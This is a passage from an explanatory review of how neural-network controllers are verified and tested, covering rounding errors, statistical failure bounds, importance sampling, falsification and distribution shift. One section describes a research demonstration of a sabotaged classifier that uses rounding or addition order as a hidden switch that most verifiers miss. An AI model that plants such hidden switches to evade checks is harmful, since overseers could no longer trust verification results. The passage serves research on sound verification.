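This makes verification much easier, because the verifier handles a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. However, the combined network processes only rebuilt images, which never exactly match real photographs. To extend the proof to a photograph, someone would have to bound its difference from the rebuilt image and prove that the controller's action stays acceptable within that bound. The training images also came from a driving simulator, and the check is open-loop.

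### Rounding and the order of addition

Proofs about neural networks usually treat the weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of addition, which varies with the processor, the software and the number of inputs the computer handles at once.

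Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, so their bounds contain the exact mathematical output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, ICML 2025) shows that these bounds may still not contain the output that the deployed computer produces.

They demonstrated this by sabotaging a network that classifies handwritten digits. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and used its result as a switch. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one setting and 0.11% in another. The switch depended on numerical precision in one version and on the order of addition in three others. One of those three worked normally on a graphics processor when given ten images at a time but failed when given one.

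Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers on the sabotaged networks, including β-CROWN, which the 2026 competition winner builds on. All eight caught the easiest order-based switch, and four caught the next one. None caught the hardest order-based switch or the switch based on precision.

This is a serious problem if the network comes from someone with a reason to hide something. It is much less worrying for a network from ordinary training, where rounding usually changes the output only slightly and affects the choice of action only when two actions are almost tied. The hardest switch also did not activate in any of the eight combinations of software, processor and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should still catch it, because nobody can list every order of addition that a complex computer might use. They do not offer such a verifier, but suggest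 that the problem becomes manageable if the computer always performs the same operations in the same order.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) accounts for finite precision in proofs that a closed-loop system stays safe for unlimited time. It extends the control-envelope method, which limits a network to actions proven safe for the plant, and treats the problem as a game. The controller picks an action, an opponent changes it by up to a stated amount, and the controller must still be able to keep the plant safe forever.

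Some envelopes that are safe with exact numbers lose this game. Suppose a robot can drive towards a wall or stop, but can't reverse. With exact numbers, it is safe if it never chooses a speed that would take it into the wall before its next decision. But if its speed can be slightly higher than commanded, the robot can creep forward even when commanded to stop, until it touches the wall. Braking earlier only delays this, but allowing the robot to reverse solves the problem.

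The same flaw appeared in a cruise control envelope that an earlier proof had shown to be safe. The envelope relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate when necessary, so braking slightly less would have voided the guarantee. After correcting the envelope, Teuber and colleagues proved that an existing network with more than 12,000 parameters stays safe even if its acceleration command is off by up to 1.0. The check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact numbers. They then generated code for a low-precision chip, with rounding error that provably stays within that limit.

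The same allowance can cover rounding, sensor errors and imprecise motors, as long as their combined effect stays within the limit. Rounding is often the smallest of these. In the robot example, the controller could tolerate an error of 0.25 in its speed, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic caused an error of at most 0.000005. The proof still relies on the equations for the cars' motion and on the assumed braking limit.

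### Can AI safety rest on proofs about a world model?

A similar dispute concerns AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. Sanjit Seshia, who worked on the track tests, is a co-author.

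The guarantee is stated relative to the world model, so both sides agree that a wrong model can void it. Supporters answer that the model can allow a range of possibilities, as the lane model did for its coefficient, rather than predict exactly what will happen. A proof that covers the whole range still holds for any error within it.

Critics doubt that such a range can be both wide enough to include reality and narrow enough to prove anything useful. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that existing models in fields like biology are far too rough to support strong guarantees about physical outcomes. Better proof tools would not help, because the problem is the accuracy of the models.

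The dispute remains unresolved in 2026, and even the narrower problem of driving has no general solution. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues say it is still an open question which physical comparisons are enough to support a claim and how far the evidence extends beyond the conditions compared. They also warn that learned simulators can reproduce recorded drives accurately and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. The supporters' approach already works fairly well for cruise control, because the proof requires little more than the equations of motion and a limit on braking. A world model for a general-purpose AI system would also have to describe how people and other software react to that system.

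## What does a test record without failures show?

A test record without failures puts an upper limit on a controller's failure rate if the runs were independent and came from the tested distribution. It can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all runs. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

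(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. The table also shows how often a controller that fails once in 110,000 runs would produce a clean record. That controller is a real case described below.

| Runs without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a controller failing once in 110,000 runs passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 99.9% |
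| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 40% |
| 330,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 5% |

A tester who makes 10,000 random runs will see no failures from this controller 91% of the time. The resulting upper limit of 1 in 3,300 on the failure rate is correct, but the clean record doesn't prove that the controller never fails. In one setting, most batches of 1.5 million ACAS Xu simulations also missed collisions that exist.

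How low the limit on the failure rate must be depends on how much harm a failure does. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million miles without an accident to show at 95% confidence that its cars are worth deploying. If one accident happened, it would need about 470 million miles in total.

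### Exact limits when some runs fail

The same reasoning works when some runs fail. For k failures in n runs, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit, and it holds for any number of runs. The usual bell-curve approximation doesn't, and when no runs fail, it gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty.

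*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many runs a tester needs to show, with 90% confidence, that a controller fails at most 5% of the time.

| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

These limits hold only if the runs are independent. Suppose a tester picks ten random starting points and runs a deterministic simulator 1,000 times from each. The record contains 10,000 successes but only ten independent results, so the 95% limit is 26%, not 0.03%.

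The tester must also set the number of runs in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs while a pass still looks possible, which saves effort but weakens the guarantee. A controller that fails just over 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of completing 45 runs without failing. If the tester responds to a failure by extending the test to 77 runs, and then to 105, its chance of passing at some point rises to about 18%.

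Picking the best of several controllers causes a similar problem. If 50 controllers each fail in 1% of runs, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them gets through 300 runs without a failure. That controller's 95% upper limit would be just under 1%, slightly below its true failure rate. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. With 50 controllers, each limit needs 99.9% confidence, so n runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 6.9/n instead of 3/n.

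### CORE-RL

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for buyers who can run a supplier's controller but can't inspect it. A run counts as a failure if the controller doesn't complete the task or exceeds a safety budget. The controller passes if the upper limit on its failure rate, at 90% confidence, is at most 5%.

The 12 controllers cover every combination of four training algorithms and three simulated tasks. In one task, a four-legged "ant" runs under a speed limit. In the other two, a simple point robot or a car drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. The algorithms are PPO and TRPO, which are standard in reinforcement learning, and their "Lagrangian" versions, which also penalize safety violations during training. Each controller made 10,000 runs under each set of conditions. Without noise, only two of the 12 passed. The table shows both of them and three that failed.

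| Controller | Task failures | Safety failures | Either | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

A buyer who counted only task failures would have accepted the first ant controller, which broke the safety limit in almost every run.

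A "fail" verdict here means that the test didn't establish a low enough failure rate. The car's TRPO-Lagrangian controller failed in 4.6% of runs, but the upper limit on its failure rate was slightly above 5%. The same controller passed when the testers added random noise to its actions, with 4.4% failures and an upper limit of 4.9%. The difference is well within sampling variation, so the noise probably didn't make the controller safer, and verdicts this close to the threshold depend partly on chance.

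Sensor noise had a much larger effect than action noise. Random noise of 5% of each sensor's range raised the failure rate of the point robot's best controller from 2.9% to 38.9%, while action noise of 10% left it at 3.0%. GS and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction across all nine combinations of noise levels, so the nine limits hold together, but they don't cover the noise levels in between. The results also can't show which training algorithm is best, because each algorithm was trained only once on each task.

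CORE-RL also gives a lower limit on the average return, using Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of possible returns. For the point robot's best controller, the average was 21.7 and the lower limit was −278.3. The limit is so low because the calculation allows for a range of about 20,000, so a few disastrous runs could pull the true average far below the observed one. The limit applies only to the average, although the paper describes it as the minimum reward that the agent would receive.

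### Limits on scores instead of counts

A failure count doesn't distinguish a near miss from a comfortable success, but a robustness score for each run does. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* puts statistical limits on these scores. It reverses their sign to turn them into losses, so higher is worse, and uses two measures from finance. At the 90% level, the value at risk is the loss that 90% of runs don't exceed, and the conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 10% of runs. A value at risk of −0.09 therefore means that 90% of runs have robustness scores of at least 0.09.

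With 50,000 independent runs, the paper's method uses the 91.6th percentile of the recorded losses as a 95% upper limit on the true 90th percentile. The method needs about 900 runs to give any such limit. A simpler calculation gives one with only 29 runs, because the chance that all 29 fall in the best 90% of outcomes is 0.9^29, or 4.7%. We can therefore be 95% confident that at least 90% of all runs would do at least as well as the worst of the 29. Bounding the conditional value at risk also requires a known limit on the worst possible loss, because no sample can rule out a very rare but enormous loss.

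The paper applied both measures to six neural networks that steer a small race car through a hallway using laser distance readings. All six had negative values with ideal readings, like those used in training, and positive values with altered readings. The network with the lowest value at risk on ideal readings had the highest on readings generated by a model of the real sensor. Each limit was valid only for the conditions it was calculated for. Even with a negative value at the 90% level, the car could still crash in up to a tenth of runs.

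Conformal prediction makes a statement about the next run instead. Suppose that 99 test runs and one future run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 results is equally likely. Each run then has the same chance of being the worst, so the future run has at most a 1% chance of scoring below all 99 test runs. If their lowest score was 0.2, the prediction is that the next run will score at least 0.2. In general, the next run scores at least as high as the k-th lowest of n test runs with a probability of at least

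1 − k/(n + 1).

This 1% is lower than the 3% that the rule of three gives for 99 clean runs, but the two figures mean different things. The 1% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new test runs, so it doesn't apply to one controller with one particular record. For example, a controller that fails in 3% of runs passes all 99 tests about 5% of the time, and its next run then still has a 3% chance of failing.

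Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. If a tester shuffles a fixed list of 100 tracks, tests on 99 and predicts the result on the last, the results are exchangeable but not independent. If the motor wears out during testing, the results are neither exchangeable nor independent, because later runs tend to be worse. Limits that still hold when conditions change require further assumptions.

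### Learning where failures are likely

Most runs in random testing are easy cases. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, tried to find the hard ones. They tested five agents that controlled a simulated humanoid, which started in a random pose and had to stand without falling. Another five agents drove a simulated car around random tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each entry is the median over five agents, with the range in brackets.

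| Method | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) |
| Repeating starts that led to failures in training | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) | Too few usable starts |
| Learned failure predictor | 33 (19 to 56) | 5 (3 to 11) |

Training the humanoid took about 275,000 episodes. A random test of the same length would still miss every failure of the median agent about 8% of the time. (An appendix to the paper puts the chance of missing every failure above 50% even after twice the expected number of episodes, but it is about 13.5%.)

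The failure predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from a given start. It can't learn this from the finished agent, which hardly ever fails, so Uesato and colleagues used weaker versions of the same agent from earlier in training, which fell much more often. They trained the network on records of those training episodes, using the starting pose, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the actions to predict whether the humanoid fell.

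To search for a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran the finished agent only from the pose the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The network's estimates don't have to be accurate for this to work, because the ranking of the poses stays the same even if every estimate is a hundred times too high.

In normal use, the agent fails about once in 110,000 episodes. The figure of 33 episodes isn't a failure rate, because the search picked the poses.

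The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. If early versions fall mostly from poses with bent knees, while the finished agent handles those but falls when one arm is behind its back, the predictor will direct the tests to the wrong poses. The simpler method of repeating old failures had a similar problem with one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned to handle every start that had led to a failure in training but still fell from others.

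### Estimating the rate from weighted tests

Importance sampling can turn such a search into an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose 1% of starting poses are hard, and the controller falls in 1% of runs from these and never from the rest. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random runs would produce about one failure, too few for a good estimate. If the tester instead takes half of the runs from hard poses, there will be about 50 failures. Hard poses are then 50 times as common as in random runs, so the tester counts each failure as 1/50. The weighted total is about 1, and dividing it by the 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

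In general, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ Cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where Cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the normal probability of its starting condition, and q(xᵢ) is the probability of that condition in the weighted test. Uesato and colleagues made q proportional to p times the square root of the predicted failure probability, which would give the least variable estimate if the predictions were perfect. If they are poor, the estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. The only condition is that q must be above zero wherever a failure is possible.

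An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose one pose in 10,000 always causes a fall, but the predictor rates it as easy. This pose raises the true failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The weighted test has a 60% chance of never drawing it, in which case the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, and nothing in the data reveals the error. Otherwise the estimate is about 3 in 10,000 or higher, which makes the average over repeated tests correct.

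In the experiments, the method needed far fewer episodes than random testing to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The humanoid needed 15,000 weighted episodes instead of 510,000 random ones, and the car needed 750 instead of 11,000. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against up to 20 million random episodes. This is good evidence that the predictor missed no major kind of failure, but such a check is only possible when simulation takes little compute.

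The weighted estimates also helped to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so the tester could not rank them. Choosing by the weighted estimates gave a version that was more than three times as reliable. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice because reliability went up and down during training.

Testers can limit the damage from a bad predictor. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using the random tests' result if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reserves part of the weighted test for ordinary sampling, so every scenario remains possible. In that paper's simulations, the four-legged robot Go2 failed about once in 2,800 runs. At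 that rate, 50 random trials on a physical robot would have less than a 2% chance of showing any failure.

Similar methods now exist for language models. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights so that rare events become common enough to count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that, as in the humanoid case, reweighting can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

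### Falsification

If the aim is to find a failure rather than estimate a failure rate, robustness scores can guide the search. A falsification tool simulates a run, computes its score, and uses the scores so far to choose new inputs that should score lower. It repeats this until a score is negative. Scores give more guidance than pass/fail results because they show whether the last change brought the system closer to a violation.

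Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a simulated car that must not exceed 120 in its first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed. The tool chooses seven throttle and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a score of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a score of −0.2, which is a violation.

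Ten random searches of up to 1,500 simulations each never found this violation. By the rule of three, that is good evidence that fewer than 1 in 5,000 random pedal sequences break the limit. But drivers don't move the pedals at random, and anyone who holds the accelerator down will break the limit. A language model given the names of the inputs generated full throttle and no braking on its first attempt.

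The next table compares three search methods on five specifications. It gives the number of searches, out of ten, that found a violation. The tool FReaK fits a simpler model to the system's behaviour and looks for violations in that model.

| Specification | Random search | Language model | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, speed limit | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| F-16, avoiding the ground | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Steam condenser with a neural controller | 0 | 0 | 10 |
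| Another neural controller ("NN") | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Car, gear changes ("AT51") | 1 | 0 | 10 |

All five specifications have violations, so every failed search in the table wrongly suggests that a specification holds. The language model did worse than random search on the last two. It was a small model from 2025 and had only 100 simulations per search, so a newer model with more simulations might do better. The gear specification is also hard for any method that follows the score. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays the same over wide ranges of inputs and doesn't show which way to change them.

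A search can also get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change raises the score although a violation exists elsewhere. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used test specifications for which a standard search finds a violation in 55% to 90% of attempts. Suppose an engineer thinks a controller has a 50% chance of having a fault. One search that finds nothing lowers this to 9% if the search detects 90% of faults, but only to 31% if it detects 55%. For a new controller, nobody knows the detection rate. Engineers can plant faults and count how many the search finds, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

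A search that finds no failures doesn't give a limit of 3/n either, because the tool selects inputs to find failures instead of drawing them from the tested distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the space of failures.

Attacks on a controller's observations have the same weakness. GS and colleagues let an attacker change the point robot's observations by up to 6%, and its best controller failed in 2.9% of runs, the same rate as without an attack. Yet random noise spread evenly over a 5% range raised the failure rate to 25%. An attacker with a 6% limit could have added the same noise. Either the paper measures the two kinds of change on different scales, or the attack was too weak to show much about robustness.

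### Persistent failures behind good averages

A controller can have a high average return and still never succeed from some starting states. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for such states and then proved that the failing runs exist. They studied two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The controllers were neural networks and short formulas that imitate a network.

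An evolutionary algorithm first searched for the starting states that led to the worst results. If a run seemed to repeat itself forever, the researchers tried to prove that it was a true cycle and not a product of rounding errors. They wrote one large equation in which each state follows from the one before and the first follows from the last. They then used interval arithmetic, the same kind of calculation that produces a verifier's interval bounds, to show that an exact solution lies very close to the approximate one.

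One formula for controlling a pendulum averaged a return of −207 over 100 runs, compared with −149 for a large neural network. Cyranka and colleagues proved that, in the simulator used for training, the formula can keep the pendulum in a repeating cycle where it never settles upright and loses at least 0.18 in reward per step. The cycle is stable, so runs that start near it stay near it. The cycle therefore affects a whole region of starting states, but that region may be small enough for 100 random runs to miss.

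Some bad runs are more worrying than others. The worst run listed for the pendulum formulas in the training simulator has a return of −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, exactly the return for a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving. The formulas apply no torque in that position, but the slightest push would get the pendulum moving.

Another formula, from earlier work, averaged −150 in the training simulator, almost the same as the large network. When the researchers switched to a cruder method of calculating the motion, the formula averaged −703 and the network −138. They proved that the formula has a persistent cycle in the changed simulator.

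The evidence against large networks is weaker. Cyranka and colleagues proved that cycles exist for one large network on the cart, but these are small wobbles near the upright position. With a shorter time step, their search also found a run with a return of about −396,000, compared with an average of 761. But they couldn't prove this result, and they had switched off the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves its track. They suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but two exercises and a handful of controllers are too few to establish a general rule.

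### An estimate of a bound is not a bound

Sampling can also produce a figure that looks like a verified radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input can move before a classifier's answer might change. Suppose the chosen class leads another by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of distance. The answer then can't switch to the other class within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. This holds if 4 is the steepest slope in the region. CLEVER estimates the steepest slope by computing slopes at random points, keeping the largest from each batch, and fitting an extreme-value distribution to those maxima. If the estimate is too low, the radius is too large.

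In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) adds a step to a network that rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/255. This barely changes the network's answers, and an attacker can fool it about as easily as before. But the network's output is now flat except where the rounded input jumps, so the slope is zero at practically every sampled point. CLEVER estimates robustness from these slopes, so it gives the network the highest possible score.

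CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also considers a staircase with very steep ramps in place of the jumps. If the ramps take up a millionth of each step, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 random samples of a single input will all miss them.

Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's slopes useless as a guide. It also defeats attacks that follow the slope. However, a successful attack proves an upper bound on the true limit and a verified radius proves a lower bound, while a CLEVER score doesn't prove either.

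In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that sampling many random points is likely to escape a region where the slopes are masked. It also extends the method to networks with steps such as rounding, which helps users who know that their network contains such a step. But Goodfellow's main objection is that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate is wrong. An attack that succeeds within the estimated radius would show that the estimate is wrong, but if no attack succeeds, the user still can't tell.

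## What do robustness figures say about conditions that were not tested?

A robustness figure supports conclusions about untested conditions only with an added assumption about how those conditions differ from the tested ones. For some kinds of difference, researchers can then prove a limit on how much worse the controller will perform. For the rest, the best evidence comes from experiments that tested controllers with good robustness figures under changed conditions.

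### A limit for a shift of known size

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Failure is an event. So if a controller fails with probability p in the tested distribution, and the conditions in use are at distance d from it, the failure rate in use is at most

p + d.

With p = 0.1% and d = 5%, the limit is 5.1%, and nobody can lower it much without further assumptions. Suppose a car's tests never included ice, 5% of its real trips are icy, and the other trips are like the tests. If the car crashes on every icy trip, its overall failure rate is 5.095%.

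More testing under the same conditions soon helps very little. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure put p, the failure rate under those conditions, below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Three million would put it below 0.0001%, but the upper limit on the failure rate in real use would only fall from 5.1% to just over 5%.

The distance d has to compare whole runs, not single steps. If the wind at each step has a 1% chance of being stronger than anything in the tests, 63% of runs with 100 steps contain at least one such gust, so d is 63%. The comparison also has to include everything that affects the outcome, such as motor wear.

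### Shifts that are small but everywhere

Total variation distance measures how often conditions differ, not by how much. If every test flight carried exactly 200 grams and every real flight carries 201, d is 100% and the limit is useless, although the extra gram hardly matters.

The Wasserstein distance solves this problem. It is the smallest average distance that the cases in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Here it is 1 gram. If a controller's cost changes by at most L per unit of change in the conditions, a shift of Wasserstein distance ρ raises the average cost by at most L × ρ. For example, the lane controller multiplies the vehicle's starting distance by 0.349 over ten steps, so if the starting positions move by 0.1 on average, the average final distance rises by at most 0.035.

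This doesn't directly limit the failure rate, because a tiny change can turn a success into a failure. Robustness scores fill the gap. A run can fail under the new conditions only if its tested counterpart scored below some margin m, or if its score dropped by at least m. If the score changes by at most L per unit, the failure rate is therefore at most

(share of tested runs that scored below m) + Lρ/m.

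Suppose the vehicle has to be within 0.4 of the middle after ten steps. Every run that starts between −0.8 and 0.8 scores at least 0.121, so if the starts move by 0.01 on average, at most 2.9% of runs fail. The limit is above zero because a small average shift can include a few large ones. An average of 1 extra gram could mean that one flight in 500 carries an extra 500 grams.

In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) build the penalty L × ρ into training. PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a controller drawn at random from a learned distribution of controllers. Their upper bound on its average cost is the sum of the cost in the training runs, the penalty, and an allowance for the limited number of runs. Because L depends on the controller, minimizing this sum favours controllers that are less sensitive to disturbances.

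Herceg and Antunes tested the method on a simple simulated system with ten time steps and ρ = 0.08. This allows a fairly large shift, which could move the averages of all 22 random inputs by 0.017 each, when their standard deviation was 0.02. Under a shifted distribution, the ordinary bound with ρ = 0 was too low for every size of training set, while the robust bound held. The robust method's controllers also had lower costs. But they chose a shift that stayed inside the certified radius, so the experiment is no evidence that real shifts would stay inside it.

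### Who chooses the distance?

Whoever uses these formulas has to supply d and ρ. Nobody can measure them before deployment, because they compare the tests with conditions that nobody has recorded yet. Weather records or traffic statistics can help estimate them, but only for the conditions those data cover.

Recordings from real use can later prove that d is large. If a detector flags 30% of real runs but only 2% of test runs, d is at least 28%, apart from sampling error. Proving that d is small is much harder. Even to show that completely unfamiliar situations make up less than 0.1% of use, an operator would need about 3,000 real runs without encountering one. If none of those runs failed, the operator could conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1% without using d.

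Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, calculate the radius, or distance between distributions, instead of assuming it. They combine an imitation policy, trained so that its errors don't compound, with a second controller that pushes the real system back towards the behaviour the model predicts. This gives a limit, known in advance, on the real system's average distance from the expert's path. However, the calculation requires known limits on the unmodelled forces and the noise, and nearby runs of the modelled system must converge at a known rate when the expert controls it.

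The formula p + d can also be used to set a limit on d. If an operator can accept a failure rate of 1% and tests show that p is below 0.1%, unfamiliar conditions can make up at most 0.9% of use. The operator may be able to enforce this limit, for example by grounding the drone when the wind exceeds the tested speeds.

### A controller changes its own conditions

Even if the weather, roads and sensors stay the same, a new controller can change the distribution of states the car encounters, because its actions affect which states come next. Suppose a network copies an expert driver correctly in 99% of recorded states. If mistakes were independent, 63% of 100-step runs would contain at least one. After a mistake, the car may enter states the expert never visited, where the 99% figure does not apply.

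*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes a similar problem for machines that can't stay upright on their own, such as humanoid robots. Engineers have to keep a simpler controller running while they collect training data, so the data mostly contain states close to balance. When the trained network starts to act, it moves the machine to other states. As in the lane example, a small constant error in its actions can build up into a much larger shift.

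Lippi recommends letting the network continue to learn slowly during use, with the simpler controller still active. That may reduce the shift, but each update produces a new controller, and certificates for the old one don't apply to it.

Test runs of the finished controller include the states that its own actions lead to, so a failure rate from these runs needs no correction for them. Figures based on another controller's runs, such as accuracy on an expert's recordings or the fraction of recorded observations that are certified, can miss those states.

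The same problem affects conformal prediction, which assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the old ones. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a margin measured under a safe controller produces a dangerous controller. A quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must never fall below zero. In the model, x changes at a rate equal to the action u, but its true rate of change is −(1 + x)u, so actions push x in the opposite direction.

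The old controller always applies u = −0.3, which in practice raises x, so every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model error (the gap between the model and reality) stays below 1.34. An engineer then designs a new controller to tolerate model errors of up to 1.34. It applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x. The model predicts that this will push x safely upwards, but x falls below zero in every run. The larger actions also increase the model error, which exceeds 1.34 every time.

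A model that gets the direction of the control wrong is an extreme case, but the same circularity arises whenever a controller depends on a model error measured under its predecessor. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by changing the controller in small steps. At each step they add an allowance for how much the change could increase the model error, then collect new runs. The allowance depends on limits on how sharply the real system responds, which again have to be known or estimated, and it can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

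### Certificates far from the training data

A verifier analyses the function a network computes without using the training data, so it can certify a radius around any input, including random noise or a sensor reading that never appeared in training.

The certified radius can even be larger where the controller is useless. For example, the one-neuron controller u = −0.2 tanh(x) can't bring back a vehicle more than 1.92 from the middle of the lane. The table gives the certified radius, within which the action changes by at most 0.05.

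| Distance from the middle | Certified radius | Can the vehicle return? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | Yes |
| 5 | 4.03 | No |

The radius is almost 16 times larger at a distance of 5 because the controller is already steering about as hard as it can, so changes in the reading make little difference. Something similar can happen in a ReLU network that chooses between actions. Far enough out in any direction, each action's score changes linearly with distance, and the gap between the best two usually keeps growing.

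A large radius therefore does not mean that an input is familiar. A system can check familiarity separately and switch to a simpler fallback controller when an input looks unusual. But the check has its own error rate, which someone has to estimate for unusual inputs as well.

### Certified training and ordinary image changes

Training for a larger certificate can also make a controller worse at handling changes that the certificate doesn't cover. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, reported this for Atari games. The paper compares ordinary policies with policies from two methods that train for certified robustness to small pixel changes, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. (RADIAL is the training method of Oikarinen and colleagues.)

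Korkmaz made simple changes to the images, some of them tiny, that require no knowledge of the network. In the game Bank Heist, an attack designed for the ordinary policy cut that policy's score to 15, and rotating the image by 1.4 degrees cut it to 2.

In Korkmaz's clearest result, brightening the image by adding a constant of between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made a policy with certified training lose almost all of its score, while the ordinary policy lost almost none. Korkmaz also varied contrast, rotation and compression artefacts, and concluded that ordinary policies were more robust over a wide range of settings.

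A second comparison used fixed settings, and its results were less clear. The table shows the share of the achievable score that each policy lost in Bank Heist, averaged over ten runs.

| Change to the image | Ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97.1% | 88.1% | 95.9% |
| Compression artefacts | 98.4% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Blur | 98.3% | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
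| Shift by one pixel in each direction | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Change of perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these changes ruined every policy, so we can't tell from them which is more robust. Korkmaz had picked the settings for the ordinary policies. In the one row with a large difference, a policy with certified training did far better. In Pong, blur also hurt both policies with certified training less than the ordinary one, and the other changes again ruined all three. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that certified training can reduce robustness to some ordinary changes, such as brightness, but doesn't always.

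None of this contradicts the certificates, which for Atari policies typically cover changes of about one brightness level per pixel. Korkmaz suggests that training against attacks may leave a network vulnerable to brightness changes because attacks mostly add fine detail, while a brightness change affects the image as a whole. The measurements confirm that the patterns differ, but not that this difference caused the losses.

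A follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), examined which small changes to an image most affect a policy's decisions. Certified training replaced these weak points with different ones, which varied more over time. This fits the earlier result, though both studies are by the same author and this one measured sensitivity rather than scores.

### Stress tests of robot policies

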